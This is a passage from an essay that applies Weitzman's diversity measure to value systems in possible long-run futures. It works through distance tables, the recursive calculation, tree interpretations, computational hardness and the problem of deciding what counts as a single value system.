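# Measuring diversity among value systems with Weitzman-style distance measures

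## The problem of measuring how different a future's values are

A diversity measure uses facts about the members of a collection to calculate a single number for how varied the collection is. Ecologists have several such measures for species. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Diversity* (1992) how to calculate a set's diversity from the distances between its members. He later applied the method to endangered birds, but in principle it could also apply to value systems, meaning whatever people, groups or whole civilizations ultimately care about. It might then help us compare how much variety of values different futures would preserve over the very long run.

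One useful comparison is between a competitive future and a locked-in one. In a competitive future, several powers (perhaps a great many civilizations spread over many stars) compete, and selection affects which value systems persist. In a locked-in future, one authority fixes which ones persist, and it may protect a single one or a handful. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, uses "lock-in" more broadly, for any event that makes a distribution of power, values or institutions effectively permanent. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, draws a similar contrast between a "singleton" world, with one supremely powerful AI, and a "plural" world, in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AIs. Naam prefers the plural world for its safety and democracy, which are separate from how varied its values would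 be.

A competitive future isn't necessarily more diverse than one in which an authority fixes values for good. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers whether good values might have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" rivals. If the value systems that win are the ones that put everything into expansion, a thousand civilizations could end up with nearly the same aims. An authority with the power to fix values could protect two or three very different ways of life indefinitely, though it might not choose to.

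### Why a count of value systems misleads

The obvious measure is a count of the people who hold power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, takes roughly this approach. It estimates that between 10,000 and 1,000,000 people should hold power if the future is to go nearly as well as it could. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that any two powerholders differ about as much as two living humans picked at random. Forethought concedes that the assumption is probably wrong where it matters most, because people who seize power together, such as the staff of one AI lab, would tend to have similar backgrounds and be much more alike. Ten of them could easily have less diverse values than three strangers.

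Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, lists estimated genetic distances between the fifteen living crane species, in units roughly proportional to the mismatch between two species' DNA. The pairwise distances among the Eurasian, hooded and red-crowned cranes are 7, 24 and 33, while the distance between the black crowned crane and the demoiselle crane is 417. Counting species would rank the three close relatives as more diverse than the two distant ones, even though the largest distance among the three is less than a tenth of the distance between the two. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, raises the same objection to every measure that counts types, since such a measure gives two species of ant the same score as an ant and a primate.

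The same objection applies to values. Suppose one future has three civilizations that all pursue pleasure and disagree only about how to weigh a short ecstasy against a long contentment. Another has two civilizations, one pursuing pleasure and the other devoted to a sacred order it would die to uphold. Counting value systems would make the first future more diverse, even though its three are nearly identical. The count is also easy to inflate, because it would double if each of the three pleasure-seeking civilizations split in two over some further detail, even though hardly anyone would have come to care about anything new.

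### Value systems, distances and diversity functions

To do better than a count, one has to bring in how unlike the members are. That takes some definitions.

A *value system* is what an agent, group or civilization ultimately cares about. One can represent it as a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, as a utility function (which gives every outcome a number, and so can also record how much better one outcome is than another), or as a list of commitments such as "never punish the innocent". It doesn't include things wanted only as a means to something else. Two civilizations that both want more energy could still have very different value systems if one wants it to make its people happy and the other to build temples.

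A *distance* is a nonnegative number that measures how different two value systems are, and it is the same in both directions. A *diversity function* assigns each set of value systems a single number for its diversity. Counting the value systems in a set is a diversity function that ignores distance.

Four invented value systems illustrate these ideas. System A values pleasure. System B values satisfied preferences, meaning that people get what they want, whether or not it feels good. System C puts individual rights first, and system D values devotion to a sacred order. The distances between them are as follows.

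| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (pleasure) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **B** (satisfied preferences) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| **C** (individual rights) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **D** (sacred order) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These distances are stipulated rather than measured or derived from a theory of value. They reflect a rough judgment that A and B will usually recommend the same things, since both are concerned with how well individual lives go, while C limits what anyone may do to a person for the sake of the total, and D locates what matters entirely outside individual lives. A reader could reasonably put C and D closer than 10, because both forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. The distances also fit a family tree in which A and B are the last branches to split. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the distances between real value systems may well not fit a tree.

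Suppose value systems A, B and C survive competition, while a locked-in future protects only A and D. The competitive future is more diverse by number of value systems, three to two, but the locked-in future is more diverse by widest gap, 10 to 6. The widest gap is also a poor measure, because it gives no credit for adding C to a world that already has A and D, even though C is at least 6 away from both. A sensible diversity function should probably give C substantial credit in that world and B only a little.

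### Where the tool comes from

Weitzman's proposal began as a complaint about conservation. People in many fields say they want to preserve diversity, and Weitzman asked which diversity function they are trying to maximize. The proposed measure, now known as Weitzman diversity, assigns a starting value to a set with one member, then adds each further member's distance to the nearest member already in the set. The set's diversity is the largest total that any order of adding members gives.

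Weitzman (1995), in *Diversity functions*, noted that people lament lost diversity in languages, landmark buildings and "even ways of life", as well as in animals, but have no usable measure for trading one form of diversity against another. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, called the fuzziness of the objective function the core issue in the subject.

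In the crane study, Weitzman argued that if nobody can say how dissimilar two things are, it is hard to see how anyone could say how diverse a larger collection is, since diversity is meant to extend dissimilarity from two objects to many. This argument seems right, but it only makes distances a precondition for measuring diversity. It leaves open whether distances are enough and how best to combine them.

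In the crane study, Weitzman also separates diversity from other reasons for saving something. He remarked that people who want to save the whooping crane in the name of diversity often mean that the bird is beautiful or majestic. Those are direct benefits, which can be valued separately and added afterwards. The distinction matters even more for value systems, because nearly everyone holds one. Someone who wants C to survive because people really do have rights is defending C on its merits, and would defend it just as hard if many similar views existed.

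### Three questions to keep apart

The phrase "preserving diversity of values" conflates three questions: how diverse a set of value systems is, how much of the existing diversity survives, and whether diversity is good.

A future can be more diverse than the present without preserving any of the present's value systems. If A, B, C and D all died out and four new value systems replaced them, each at distance 10 from the other three and far from all of the old ones, the new world would be more diverse than the old one. Anyone who cares about continuity with what humans now value will want to know which value systems a future contains as well as its diversity score.

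Accounting for survival also requires probabilities. In the crane study, Weitzman consulted crane specialists and gave each species a best-guess chance of extinction in the wild within 50 years, from 0.01 for the sandhill crane to 0.35 for the Siberian and whooping cranes. There are no estimates this definite for value systems, though some research bears on whether variety is shrinking now. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and found evidence of falling conceptual diversity that coincided with the release of new model versions. The paper presents this as partial support for its hypothesis that feedback between people and language models entrenches false beliefs across a population. A narrower range of concepts in chats is at most weak evidence about values, since people can talk about fewer things and still care about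 as many.

A diversity function cannot settle the ethical question of whether diversity is good. A civilization devoted to cruelty would be far from A, B and C, so adding it would raise the score. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that moral diversity is valuable for its own sake, at least within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. One can accept or reject that view whether or not one can measure moral diversity.

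### How far the literature has gone

Livermore comes closest to applying Weitzman's function to whole worlds. He proposes using it to compare worlds by the diversity of their subjective experience, as part of an argument that more varied experience makes a world better, other things being equal. He suggests measuring distances between whole lives and works through a toy case with three people, but no real case. The distance between two people's lives would also be a poor measure of the distance between their value systems, because a farmer and a sailor may agree on everything that ultimately matters yet lead lives with little in common.

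In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) discuss moral diversity and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet considered whether it has intrinsic value. They cite Weitzman's measure and alternatives to it, including a definition by Andy Stirling that combines the number of categories, how evenly the elements are spread across them, and how different the categories are. They do not apply any of these to moral views.

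The closest thing to an actual calculation compares present-day cultures and AI agents. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed groups of five agents to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Each agent answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on moral, political and religious attitudes. The distance between two agents is the straight-line distance between their lists of answers, divided by the largest distance the questionnaire allows. The group's diversity is the average distance over all pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100. When all five agents used the same language model, the highest score among the 18 models tested was 36.12. The majority answers of real respondents in the same five countries scored 44.07.

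One can compute a value diversity score from answers to a questionnaire. The human figure compares only five national majorities, so it leaves out all disagreement within each country. A worse problem for comparing futures is that an average can fall when a set gains a member. In the four-system example, A and D alone have an average distance of 10. Adding B lowers the average over the three pairs to about 7.3. A planner who judged futures by average distance could conclude that wiping out B was an improvement. Xu and colleagues also report a second score, which averages only the links needed to connect all the agents, and in this example it falls further, from 10 to 6. Weitzman diversity is a sum, and adding a member never lowers it.

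As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a calculation of this kind for the value systems of future civilizations, with Weitzman's function or any other. Part of the reason is presumably that future civilizations can't fill in a questionnaire, so someone would have to specify their values by hand. A person who wanted to attempt the calculation anyway would need to do the following, in this order:

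1. Decide what counts as one value system. Weitzman left the corresponding question open for wildlife, where one could measure diversity among individuals, species or entire ecosystems. A civilization with an official creed and a billion dissenters could count as one value system or as many.
2. Choose a distance, for instance by comparing how two value systems rank the same outcomes, and find out how much the results change under another reasonable choice.
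3. Combine the distances into one number for each set.
4. Allow for shares, meaning the fraction of people, power or resources that each value system governs. A sacred order with one remaining monastery is present in a future, but hardly in the way that it would be if it ran half the galaxy.
5. Allow for uncertain survival, by averaging the diversity over all the possible patterns of survivors, weighted by their probabilities.
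6. Decide what the resulting number is worth, and how much of anything else it would be reasonable to give up for a higher one.

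## Weitzman's diversity function and how to calculate it

The third of these steps, combining the distances, is the easiest to understand on its own because it needs little more than a table of distances. Weitzman's rule works the same way on the table for A, B, C and D as on a table for birds.

### The recursion

The calculation starts with the distance between a single item and a whole set. If Q is a set of value systems and j is a value system outside it, then

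d(j, Q) = the minimum of d(j, i) over all i in Q.

Here i stands for each member of Q in turn, and d(j, i) is the distance between j and that member. So d(j, Q) is the distance from j to the nearest member of Q. For example, system C is 6 away from A and 10 away from D, so its distance to the set {A, D} is 6.

Now let V(S) stand for the diversity of a set S. Weitzman's rule is

V(S) = the maximum over all i in S of [ V(S without i) + d(i, S without i) ].

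"S without i" means the members of S that remain after i is removed. For each member i, one finds the diversity of S without i and adds the distance from i to its nearest relative among the remaining members. The diversity of S is the largest of these sums.

The rule is recursive because V appears on both sides of the equation. The set on the right always has one member fewer, so applying the rule repeatedly ends at sets with a single member. These need a starting value, d0, which is 10 in the four-system example. Reversing the order of the removals gives a simpler form of the rule, which adds members one at a time in whichever order yields the largest total.

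The starting value is chosen partly for convenience. For the cranes, Weitzman used 680, the genetic distance from the crane family to the limpkin, its nearest relative among other birds. Every set with at least one member includes the starting value exactly once, so changing it doesn't affect which of two such sets is more diverse, or by how many points. It does change the percentage difference, so a claim that one future keeps "a quarter more diversity" than another means little unless the starting value is known. For example, with a starting value of 10, a set that scores 20 is 11 percent more diverse than one that scores 18. If the starting value were 0, the same sets would score 10 and 8, a difference of 25 percent.

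### The four value systems

The diversity of a pair is the starting value plus the distance between its members. That makes 12 for {A, B}, 16 for {A, C} or {B, C}, and 20 for any pair that includes D.

Removing C from {A, B, C} leaves {A, B}, which scores 12, and C is 6 away from its nearest relative in that set, for a total of 18. Removing A leaves {B, C}, which scores 16, and A is 2 away from B, so the total is again 18. Removing B also gives 18.

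We calculate the full set's score the same way. Taking out D leaves a set that scores 18, and D is 10 away from everything in that set, so the full set scores 28. In the simpler form, we can start with A and add D, C and B, which gives 10 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 28. The scores for all possible sets are as follows.

| Value systems present | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Any one alone | 10 |
| A and B | 12 |
| C with either A or B | 16 |
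| A, B and C | 18 |
| D with any one other | 20 |
| A, B and D | 22 |
| C and D with either A or B | 26 |
| A, B, C and D | 28 |

The competitive future in which A, B and C survive scores 18, and the locked-in future that protects only A and D scores 20, so two distant value systems score higher than three closer ones. Adding C to a world that already has A and D raises Weitzman's function by 6 points, even though the widest gap stays the same. Adding B instead raises it by 2.

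This result depends on the assumed distances. If C were more than 8 away from both A and B, the three would be more diverse than the two.

The table also shows which value systems an authority should keep if it has room for only a few and cares only about this score. With room for two, it should keep D and any one of the others. With room for three, it should keep C, D and either A or B, which would lose only 2 of the 28 points.

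### The score as the length of a tree

Picture the family tree that these distances fit, with the four value systems as tips along the bottom of a page and branches running upward and joining. The branches of A and B join at height 2. The single stem that continues from there meets C's branch at height 6, and the stem that continues from that point meets D's branch at height 10, the root of the tree. The distance between two value systems is the height at which their branches join. (It isn't the length of the path from one tip up to the junction and down to the other, which would be twice as long.)

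The branches have these lengths:

- A's own branch, 2
- B's own branch, 2
- the stem that A and B share, from height 2 to height 6, 4
- C's own branch, 6
- the stem that A, B and C share, from height 6 to height 10, 4
- D's own branch, 10

The branch lengths add up to 28, the Weitzman diversity of the full set. The sum also gives the diversity of any smaller set if we count only the branches between the root and the remaining tips. For A and D alone, the path from A to the root has length 2 + 4 + 4 and D's branch has length 10, so the diversity is 20.

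*Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025) proves in general that, when the distances are ultrametric, the tree's length equals the largest distance in the collection plus the Weitzman diversity calculated from a starting value of zero. The largest distance in the example is 10, so a starting value of 10 makes the score equal the tree's length. A larger starting value adds a stem above the root. The crane tree has such a stem because its starting value is 680 and no two cranes are more than 417 apart.

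The tree shows why losses don't simply add up. If only A or only B dies out, its own branch is lost and diversity falls by 2. If both die out, the stem they share is lost too, and diversity falls by 8. One could think of that stem as whatever A and B both care about and C doesn't. Either of them is enough to preserve it, so it counts once however many value systems share it.

### When the order matters

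Adding A, B, C and D in any order gives 28. Alphabetical order, for example, gives 10 + 2 + 6 + 10. The order doesn't matter because adding all four members counts each branch of the tree exactly once. The first member contributes the path from its tip to the root. Each later member contributes the length of branch between its tip and the point where it meets the tree so far, which equals its distance to the nearest relative already added.

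Without a tree, the score can depend on the order in which items are added. Suppose three items have distances a, b and c between them, from smallest to largest. Leaving aside the starting value, someone who begins with the closest pair counts a, then b for the third item. Someone who begins with the pair at distance b counts b, then a, for the same total of a + b. But someone who begins with the most distant pair counts c, then a, for a total of a + c. All the orders agree only if b equals c, and distances are ultrametric exactly when this holds for every three items. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, credit Weitzman with the general result that adding each member's distance to its nearest relative gives every set a unique score if and only if the distances are ultrametric.

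Real distances seldom meet the condition exactly. For the Eurasian, hooded and red-crowned cranes, the total is 31 (7 + 24) or 40 (33 + 7) depending on the order, and Weitzman's rule takes the larger.

In the simplest case, three value systems lie on a line because they differ only in how much weight they give to strangers compared with kin. L gives strangers almost none, M gives them a moderate amount, and R gives them the same weight as kin. M is one unit from both L and R, which are two units from each other. Still leaving out the starting value, adding them in the order L, M, R gives 1 + 1 = 2, while the order L, R, M gives 2 + 1 = 3. Weitzman's rule takes the largest total, so the diversity of the three is 3.

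Livermore describes the calculation differently. He picks a random member, adds the member nearest to it, then the member nearest to either of those, and so on, and sums the distances. On the line, this gives 2 from any starting point. This sum is the length of the shortest tree that connects all the members (the minimum spanning tree), which is a different measure from Weitzman's.

Suppose we add the members of a set one at a time and draw a line from each new member to the nearest one already added. Whatever the order, the lines connect the whole set, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest connecting tree. Livermore's procedure finds the smallest total that any order can give, while Weitzman's function is the largest. The mistake doesn't change the answer in Livermore's own example, because its three kinds of experience are equally distant from one another and every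 order gives the same total. It would matter for most real sets of lives or value systems.

### Why take the maximum, and what it costs

In *An overview of the Weitzman approach to diversity*, Thaon d'Arnoldi, Foulley and Ollivier (1998) derive the preference for the largest total from the requirement that a new member raise a set's diversity by at least its distance to its nearest relative. Many functions satisfy this requirement, since one could always make the scores bigger, and Weitzman's is the smallest such function.

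On the line, L and R together score 2. M is one unit away from each of them, so under the requirement the three together must score at least 3. A score of 2 would mean that M, a compromise between the two extremes, added nothing to L and R.

But the maximum has the awkward effect that L adds twice as much diversity to a world with M and R as to a world with only M, even though L's nearest relative in both is M, at the same distance. L and M together score 1, so adding L to a world with only M raises diversity by 1. M and R together also score 1, and all three score 3, so adding L to a world with M and R raises diversity by 2.

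Nehring and Puppe call this property counterintuitive. In their view, the larger a set is, the harder it should be for a newcomer to add to its diversity. They think of diversity in terms of attributes. A newcomer adds only the attributes that no existing member has, and enlarging the set can't increase the number of those. A diversity function that follows this principle is submodular. Weitzman's function isn't submodular for points on a line, but it is when the distances are ultrametric, because then a newcomer always adds exactly its distance to the nearest existing member, and enlarging the set can't increase that distance.

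This could mislead a planner who takes decisions one at a time. Suppose only M is secure, and saving each of L and R would cost the equivalent of 1.25 points of diversity. Saving either one alone adds only 1 point, so the planner declines both. But saving both would add 3 points at a total cost of 2.5.

A defender of Weitzman's function could reply that this is right, because L and R together create a gap of 2 that neither creates alone, and it is reasonable to give L some credit for that. This reply has some force if the range of opinion is what matters. It seems weaker if value systems matter because of what each cares about, since L cares about the same things whether or not R exists.

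Nehring and Puppe's formula for items on a line adds up only the gaps between neighbors, which gives 2 here, the same as Livermore's procedure. So 2 is defensible, but under a different theory of diversity, and anyone who adopts that theory has to accept that M adds no diversity when L and R are both present.

### Properties of the function

Weitzman claimed several other properties for the function, and Thaon d'Arnoldi and colleagues list the main ones. All of them follow fairly directly from taking the best order.

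Adding an exact duplicate of a member doesn't change the diversity score. In any order, the later of the two identical members is at distance zero from the earlier one, and it doesn't change any other member's nearest distance. A civilization therefore can't inflate the score by splitting into two identical halves. If the halves differ slightly, the split raises the score a little, roughly in proportion to the difference.

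Adding a member that differs from all the existing ones always raises the score. One of the available orders puts the new member last, and its total is the old score plus the new member's distance to the nearest existing member. The new score is the maximum over all orders, so it can't be lower than that total. Thaon d'Arnoldi and colleagues point out that variance, a standard measure of spread, doesn't have this property, because the variance of a mixture of populations can go up when some of them disappear.

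The score also rises if all the distances rise, because the score is the largest of the orders' totals and each total is a sum of distances.

Small errors in the distances cause only small errors in the score. If no distance is wrong by more than one unit, each member after the first adds at most one unit of error, so the score of a set of four can be off by at most 3. This is the most important property in practice, since nobody will ever measure the distance between two value systems very precisely. Still, errors of one unit can reverse a lead of 20 to 18. If A and B were really 3 apart, C were 7 from each, and D were 9 from A, then A, B and C would score 20, and A and D would score 19.

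### The cost of computation

One can do all this by hand for four value systems, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the set. A set of fifteen has about 1.3 trillion.

Weitzman found that the member to remove at each stage is always one of the two closest together. This greatly shortens the calculation, because there are only two candidates to try, however large the set. Thaon d'Arnoldi and colleagues illustrate this with a gorilla, an orangutan and two species of gibbon. The gibbons are the closest pair, at distance 126. Removing the first gibbon leaves three species with a diversity of 855, and removing the second leaves three with a diversity of 889. The diversity of all four is the larger figure plus the distance between the gibbons, 889 + 126 = 1,015, leaving out the starting value.

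With two candidates at each stage, each additional member can still double the work. Fifteen members give at most 16,384 paths to check, but 29 can give more than 268 million. When Thaon d'Arnoldi and colleagues ran the full calculation on 29 breeds of cattle in the late 1990s, it took more than eight days. They also ran a version that chose at random between the two candidates at each stage, repeating it 10,000 times and keeping the best total. That took 20 minutes and came within 4 percent of the true score of 13,722. A modern computer would be far faster, but even a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more members in the same time.

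*The Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2001) proposes a rule for choosing which member to remove at each stage. The rule removes the member with the closest neighbor, breaking ties by the second-closest neighbor and so on, and adds up the removed members' distances to their closest neighbors. The paper presents a proof that the total always equals Weitzman diversity, but a set of seven value systems is a counterexample. One system is at the hub of a wheel, three others lie at distance 1 from it, and each of those three is at distance 1 from a different system on the rim. All other distances are 2. The rule removes the hub first, because it has the most neighbors at distance 1, and gives a total of 8. Adding the three rim systems first, then the hub, then the three in between gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9.

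There is probably no fast way to calculate Weitzman's diversity function for every set. *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* (Arenas, Merkl and colleagues, 2024) proves that the calculation is NP-hard, which settles a question Weitzman had left open. A fast method for every set would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, none of which is thought to have one.

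Their proof uses distances like those in the wheel. Suppose that any two members are either close, at distance 1, or far apart, at distance 2. The best order begins with the largest group in which no two members are close, because each member of this group after the first adds 2, and every later member adds only 1. Calculating the diversity of the set therefore also gives the size of that group, and finding that size is a well-known hard problem.

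Arenas and colleagues are computer scientists who want to choose a few varied answers from a large database. They also show that the problem remains hard even if every item is a list of five entries and the distance between two items is the number of entries on which they differ. So a short list of commitments for each value system wouldn't make the calculation easy.

If the distance is ultrametric, taking the value systems in any order gives the correct diversity score. Arenas and colleagues show that one can also quickly find the most diverse subset of a given size, which is the problem facing an authority that can protect only a limited number of value systems.

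This is unlikely to be the main obstacle in practice. A comparison of futures would probably start with about a dozen value systems, since someone has to supply a distance for every pair, and the score for a dozen is easy to calculate. For a thousand civilizations with no family tree, one would have to estimate the score by trying many orders and keeping the highest total. The total from any order is a lower limit on the true score, so this estimate can only err by being too low.

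### The tree for fifteen cranes

Weitzman's calculation produces a tree even when the distances don't fit one. Each step joins the two closest members at a height equal to the distance between them, removes whichever of the two leaves the more diverse set behind, and repeats this with the remaining members. The total branch length still equals the diversity score.

For L, M and R, this means joining M to one of its neighbors, say L, at height 1. M then drops out, and L and R join at height 2. In the resulting tree, M is as far from R as L is, although the actual distance between M and R is only 1. Joining M to R first would give a different tree with the same total length. The tree only approximates the distances, even though the score is exact.

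For the cranes, the procedure gives a tree that mostly makes biological sense. The two crowned cranes of Africa split off from the others very early. The demoiselle and blue cranes are each other's closest relatives. The Eurasian, hooded, whooping, black-necked and red-crowned cranes, all northern species, form a tight cluster. Weitzman is fairly confident of these groupings. He gives about a three in four chance that the sarus crane and the brolga are sister species, and he doesn't trust the positions of the wattled, Siberian and sandhill cranes, which small errors in the data could change.

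Weitzman calls the result a "maximum likelihood" evolutionary tree because, under certain assumptions about how kinship affects survival, it is the branching history that gives the highest probability that all fifteen species would exist today. García, Corral and Cañón, in *Combining Inter- and Intrapopulation Information with the Weitzman Approach to Diversity Conservation*, find the tree informative but object that the label is, strictly speaking, wrong. They call the distances it implies "as if" distances, which seems a fair description of what happens to M and R.

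The uncertainty about where the wattled, Siberian and sandhill cranes belong in the evolutionary tree doesn't worry Weitzman much. Wherever they belong, they are far from their nearest relatives, so losing any of them would reduce diversity a lot.

Thaon d'Arnoldi and colleagues warn against reading the tree for cattle as a pedigree, because farmers have long crossed the breeds. Moral traditions have borrowed from one another at least as freely, and their ancestry is likely to be even harder to trace. A tree of value systems could show which of them have close substitutes, but it wouldn't be evidence that A and B had a common ancestor.

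## Deciding what counts as one value system

The calculation so far has taken the members of each set as given. But anyone building a table of distances first has to decide what each row stands for and what to record about it. A civilization of ten billion people could be one row, a row for each of its churches and parties, or ten billion rows. The choice of what to record matters because the values a group or person professes can be quite different from the ones they live by.

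### People, institutions or whole civilizations

Weitzman left the choice of unit open. He noted that his model of the cranes could also include variation within a species, if anyone had measured it. Thaon d'Arnoldi and colleagues point out that without this addition, the method ignores all variation within its units.

Livermore has a small example that shows how much can depend on this. Abe, Betty and Caleb each live through three periods, and each period brings one of three equally different experiences, X, Y or Z. In Left World, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. In Right World, all three have X, Y and Z. Each world contains every experience exactly three times, so comparing experiences gives both worlds the same positive score. Comparing whole lives gives Left World a positive score and Right World zero, because everyone in Right World lives the same life.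 (Livermore leaves out the starting value.)

We can rebuild the case with ten value systems, each at distance 10 from all the others, and a starting value of 10. In a sorted world, each of ten civilizations unanimously holds a different system. In a mixed world, each of ten civilizations has equal numbers of people holding each system.

| | Diversity by person | Diversity by civilization |
|---|---|---|
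| Sorted world | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed world | 100 | 10 |

The mixed world has just as many kinds of people, but its civilizations are ten copies of one another.

Livermore prefers to compare lives rather than single experiences. He argues that it may be impossible to isolate an experience from the life around it, whereas the boundary between two people's lives is clear. That argument applies only partly to value systems. A person can certainly care about something, but a monastery can spend a thousand years following a rule that none of its monks would have chosen, and a survey of the monks would miss that rule. One could list the monastery alongside its monks without counting anything twice, because under Weitzman's function an institution whose aims match those of a member adds no diversity.

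Geneticists have the same difficulty with populations. Abhari, Colijn and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring genetic diversity across populations*, imagine two islands, each with two equally large populations of the same species. On the first island, 10 percent of one population and 90 percent of the other carry a certain variant of a gene. On the second, half of each population carries it. If diversity is the chance that two animals drawn at random from an island have different variants, both islands score 0.5. On the first island, variation within populations contributes 0.18 and differences between them contribute 0.32. On the second, the full 0.5 comes from variation within populations. Abhari and colleagues say that choosing an island to protect involves a value judgment. The first island's populations differ from each other, but the second island is the better choice if only one population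 is likely to survive.

The same goes for civilizations. If nine of the ten perished, the sorted world would keep one value system, while the mixed world could keep all ten. But a mixed civilization may not stay mixed. In an isolated population, chance eventually leaves only one variant of a gene. If each of the ten mixed civilizations drifted to unanimity in this way, with every value system equally likely to win, an average of about 6.5 value systems would survive, and the average score would be about 65. Values may not drift as genes do, because people argue and convert one another, but anyone who relies on mixed civilizations as backups should have some reason to think they will stay mixed.

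Comparing only groups can miss most of the variety. In *Genetic diversity of a large set of horse breeds raised in France*, the 19 French breeds have a total gene diversity of 0.758, of which 0.685 lies within breeds and 0.073 between them.

### Creeds, conduct and reflection

Weitzman used genetic distances mainly because biologists had measured them, and only secondarily because they might be better in principle than physical or behavioral differences. Anyone comparing value systems will be similarly drawn to professed values, which are easy to find in constitutions, sermons and questionnaires. But the values people act on may differ from the ones they profess, and so may the values they would hold after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Here is an invented future with three civilizations, scored by each of these three kinds of values, using the distances from the four-system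 example.

| | Professed | Shown in conduct | Held after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First civilization | D | A | C |
| Second civilization | C | A | C |
| Third civilization | A | A | A |
| **Diversity** | 26 | 10 | 16 |

A value system is what an agent ultimately cares about, so we can't identify it just by what the agent claims to value. That leaves how the agent acts and what it would endorse on reflection, and each of these criteria has a serious drawback.

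Conduct depends on circumstances as well as values. If ten civilizations are fighting for survival, all ten will build weapons, and an observer might conclude that they want the same things. After a century of peace, they could turn out to want very different things.

Reflective values avoid this problem, but nobody can observe them, and the result depends on assumptions about reflection. Someone who thinks that all careful thinkers would eventually agree will give nearly every future the same low diversity score. Livermore faces the choice between actual and reflective values in a thought experiment about space colonies with near-identical populations. The colonists don't mind being near-copies, but one could argue that they should. He stipulates that their well-being depends on pleasure or on their actual preferences, which keeps the question of diversity separate from how well off they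 are.

Measured diversity also depends on whether one compares ultimate aims or the rules people derive from them. Two civilizations could both ban alcohol, one because drunkenness makes people miserable and the other because drink defiles the body. Conversely, two civilizations that care only about pleasure could have opposite marriage customs because one is crowded and the other is nearly empty. A measure of which values a future preserves should compare aims. A person who wants many ways of life to continue might reasonably count customs too, but that is a different kind of diversity and should have its own score.

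Aims and rules aren't always easy to tell apart. "Never punish the innocent" can be a rule of thumb in one value system and part of what another ultimately cares about. One test is whether a system would keep the rule if it stopped serving the aim. If someone invented a harmless form of alcohol, a civilization that banned alcohol only to prevent harm would presumably lift its ban, while one that valued abstinence for its own sake would keep it.

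### Splitting and copying

In the same thought experiment, Livermore's space-faring society can send out many ships that all carry copies of the same million embryos, or fewer ships that each carry a different million. If people with the same genes and upbringing end up with the same values, the first option would score higher on a count of civilizations but lower on Weitzman diversity, which doesn't increase when an exact duplicate is added.

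Some other measures that use distances do reward copying. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) requires that a collection with duplicates never score higher than an otherwise similar one without them, and notes that average distance fails this test. For example, four civilizations at 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a line have an average distance of 5. If the middle two became copies of the two at the ends, the average would rise to 6. Weitzman diversity, with a starting value of 10, would fall from 25 to 19.

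Near-duplicates are only slightly harder to handle. If A split into ten sects, each 0.1 away from the others and still as far from B, C and D as A was, the number of value systems would rise from 4 to 13, while Weitzman diversity would rise from 28 to 28.9.

Philosophers encounter the problem of splitting when they debate how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. The simplest proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one thinks most likely. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object that the advice then depends on how one divides theories up. In their example, Sophie is 60 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism that requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 percent confident in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different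 theories, and gives each 30 percent. The theory that forbids killing is now her favorite, even though both forms of utilitarianism still require her to kill.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of My Favourite Theory in 2014, answered that two theories are versions of the same one if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation where the theories differ on what to do. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of Tracy, who is 98 percent confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, but is unsure exactly how much more. She spreads that confidence evenly over 98 versions of this view, which differ only in rare cases, and gives the remaining 2 percent to utilitarianism. The rule counts the 98 versions as separate theories, so utilitarianism is her favorite, and she must follow it even when doing so is wrong according to all 98. Gustafsson has since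 argued against My Favourite Theory.

Gustafsson and Torpman's rule would be even worse for counting the value systems of a long future. Over billions of years, almost any difference between two value systems would matter in some situation, so nearly every sect would count as separate. Measuring distances between value systems mostly avoids this problem. Tracy's 98 versions would be very close together, so listing all of them instead of one would hardly change the measured diversity.

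Small distances can still add up. If A split into a thousand sects instead of ten, still 0.1 apart, the score would rise from 28 to 127.9, and most of it would come from disagreements among people who care about pleasure. The score would also be very sensitive to errors in the distances. If the sects were really 0.02 apart, it would be about 48.

One remedy is to treat value systems closer than some threshold as the same, but this doesn't always produce clear groups. Of the three value systems on a line, L, M and R, M is close to both L and R, but L and R are not close to each other. Nehring and Puppe describe a proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to count the smallest number of groups such that everything within a group is similar. That number is two here, but M could be grouped with either L or R. With a threshold, a tiny change in one distance can also merge or separate two value systems. This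 violates another requirement in *Measuring Diversity*, that the score change smoothly with the distances. If a threshold is necessary, it would be wise to try more than one.

### Agents in conflict with themselves

Many agents don't have a single value system. A person or a culture can be torn between pleasure and sacred duty. MacAskill and Ord represent someone unsure about morality by that person's confidence in each moral theory. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model such a person as parts, each committed to a different theory, that bargain with one another. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* also takes a bargaining approach.

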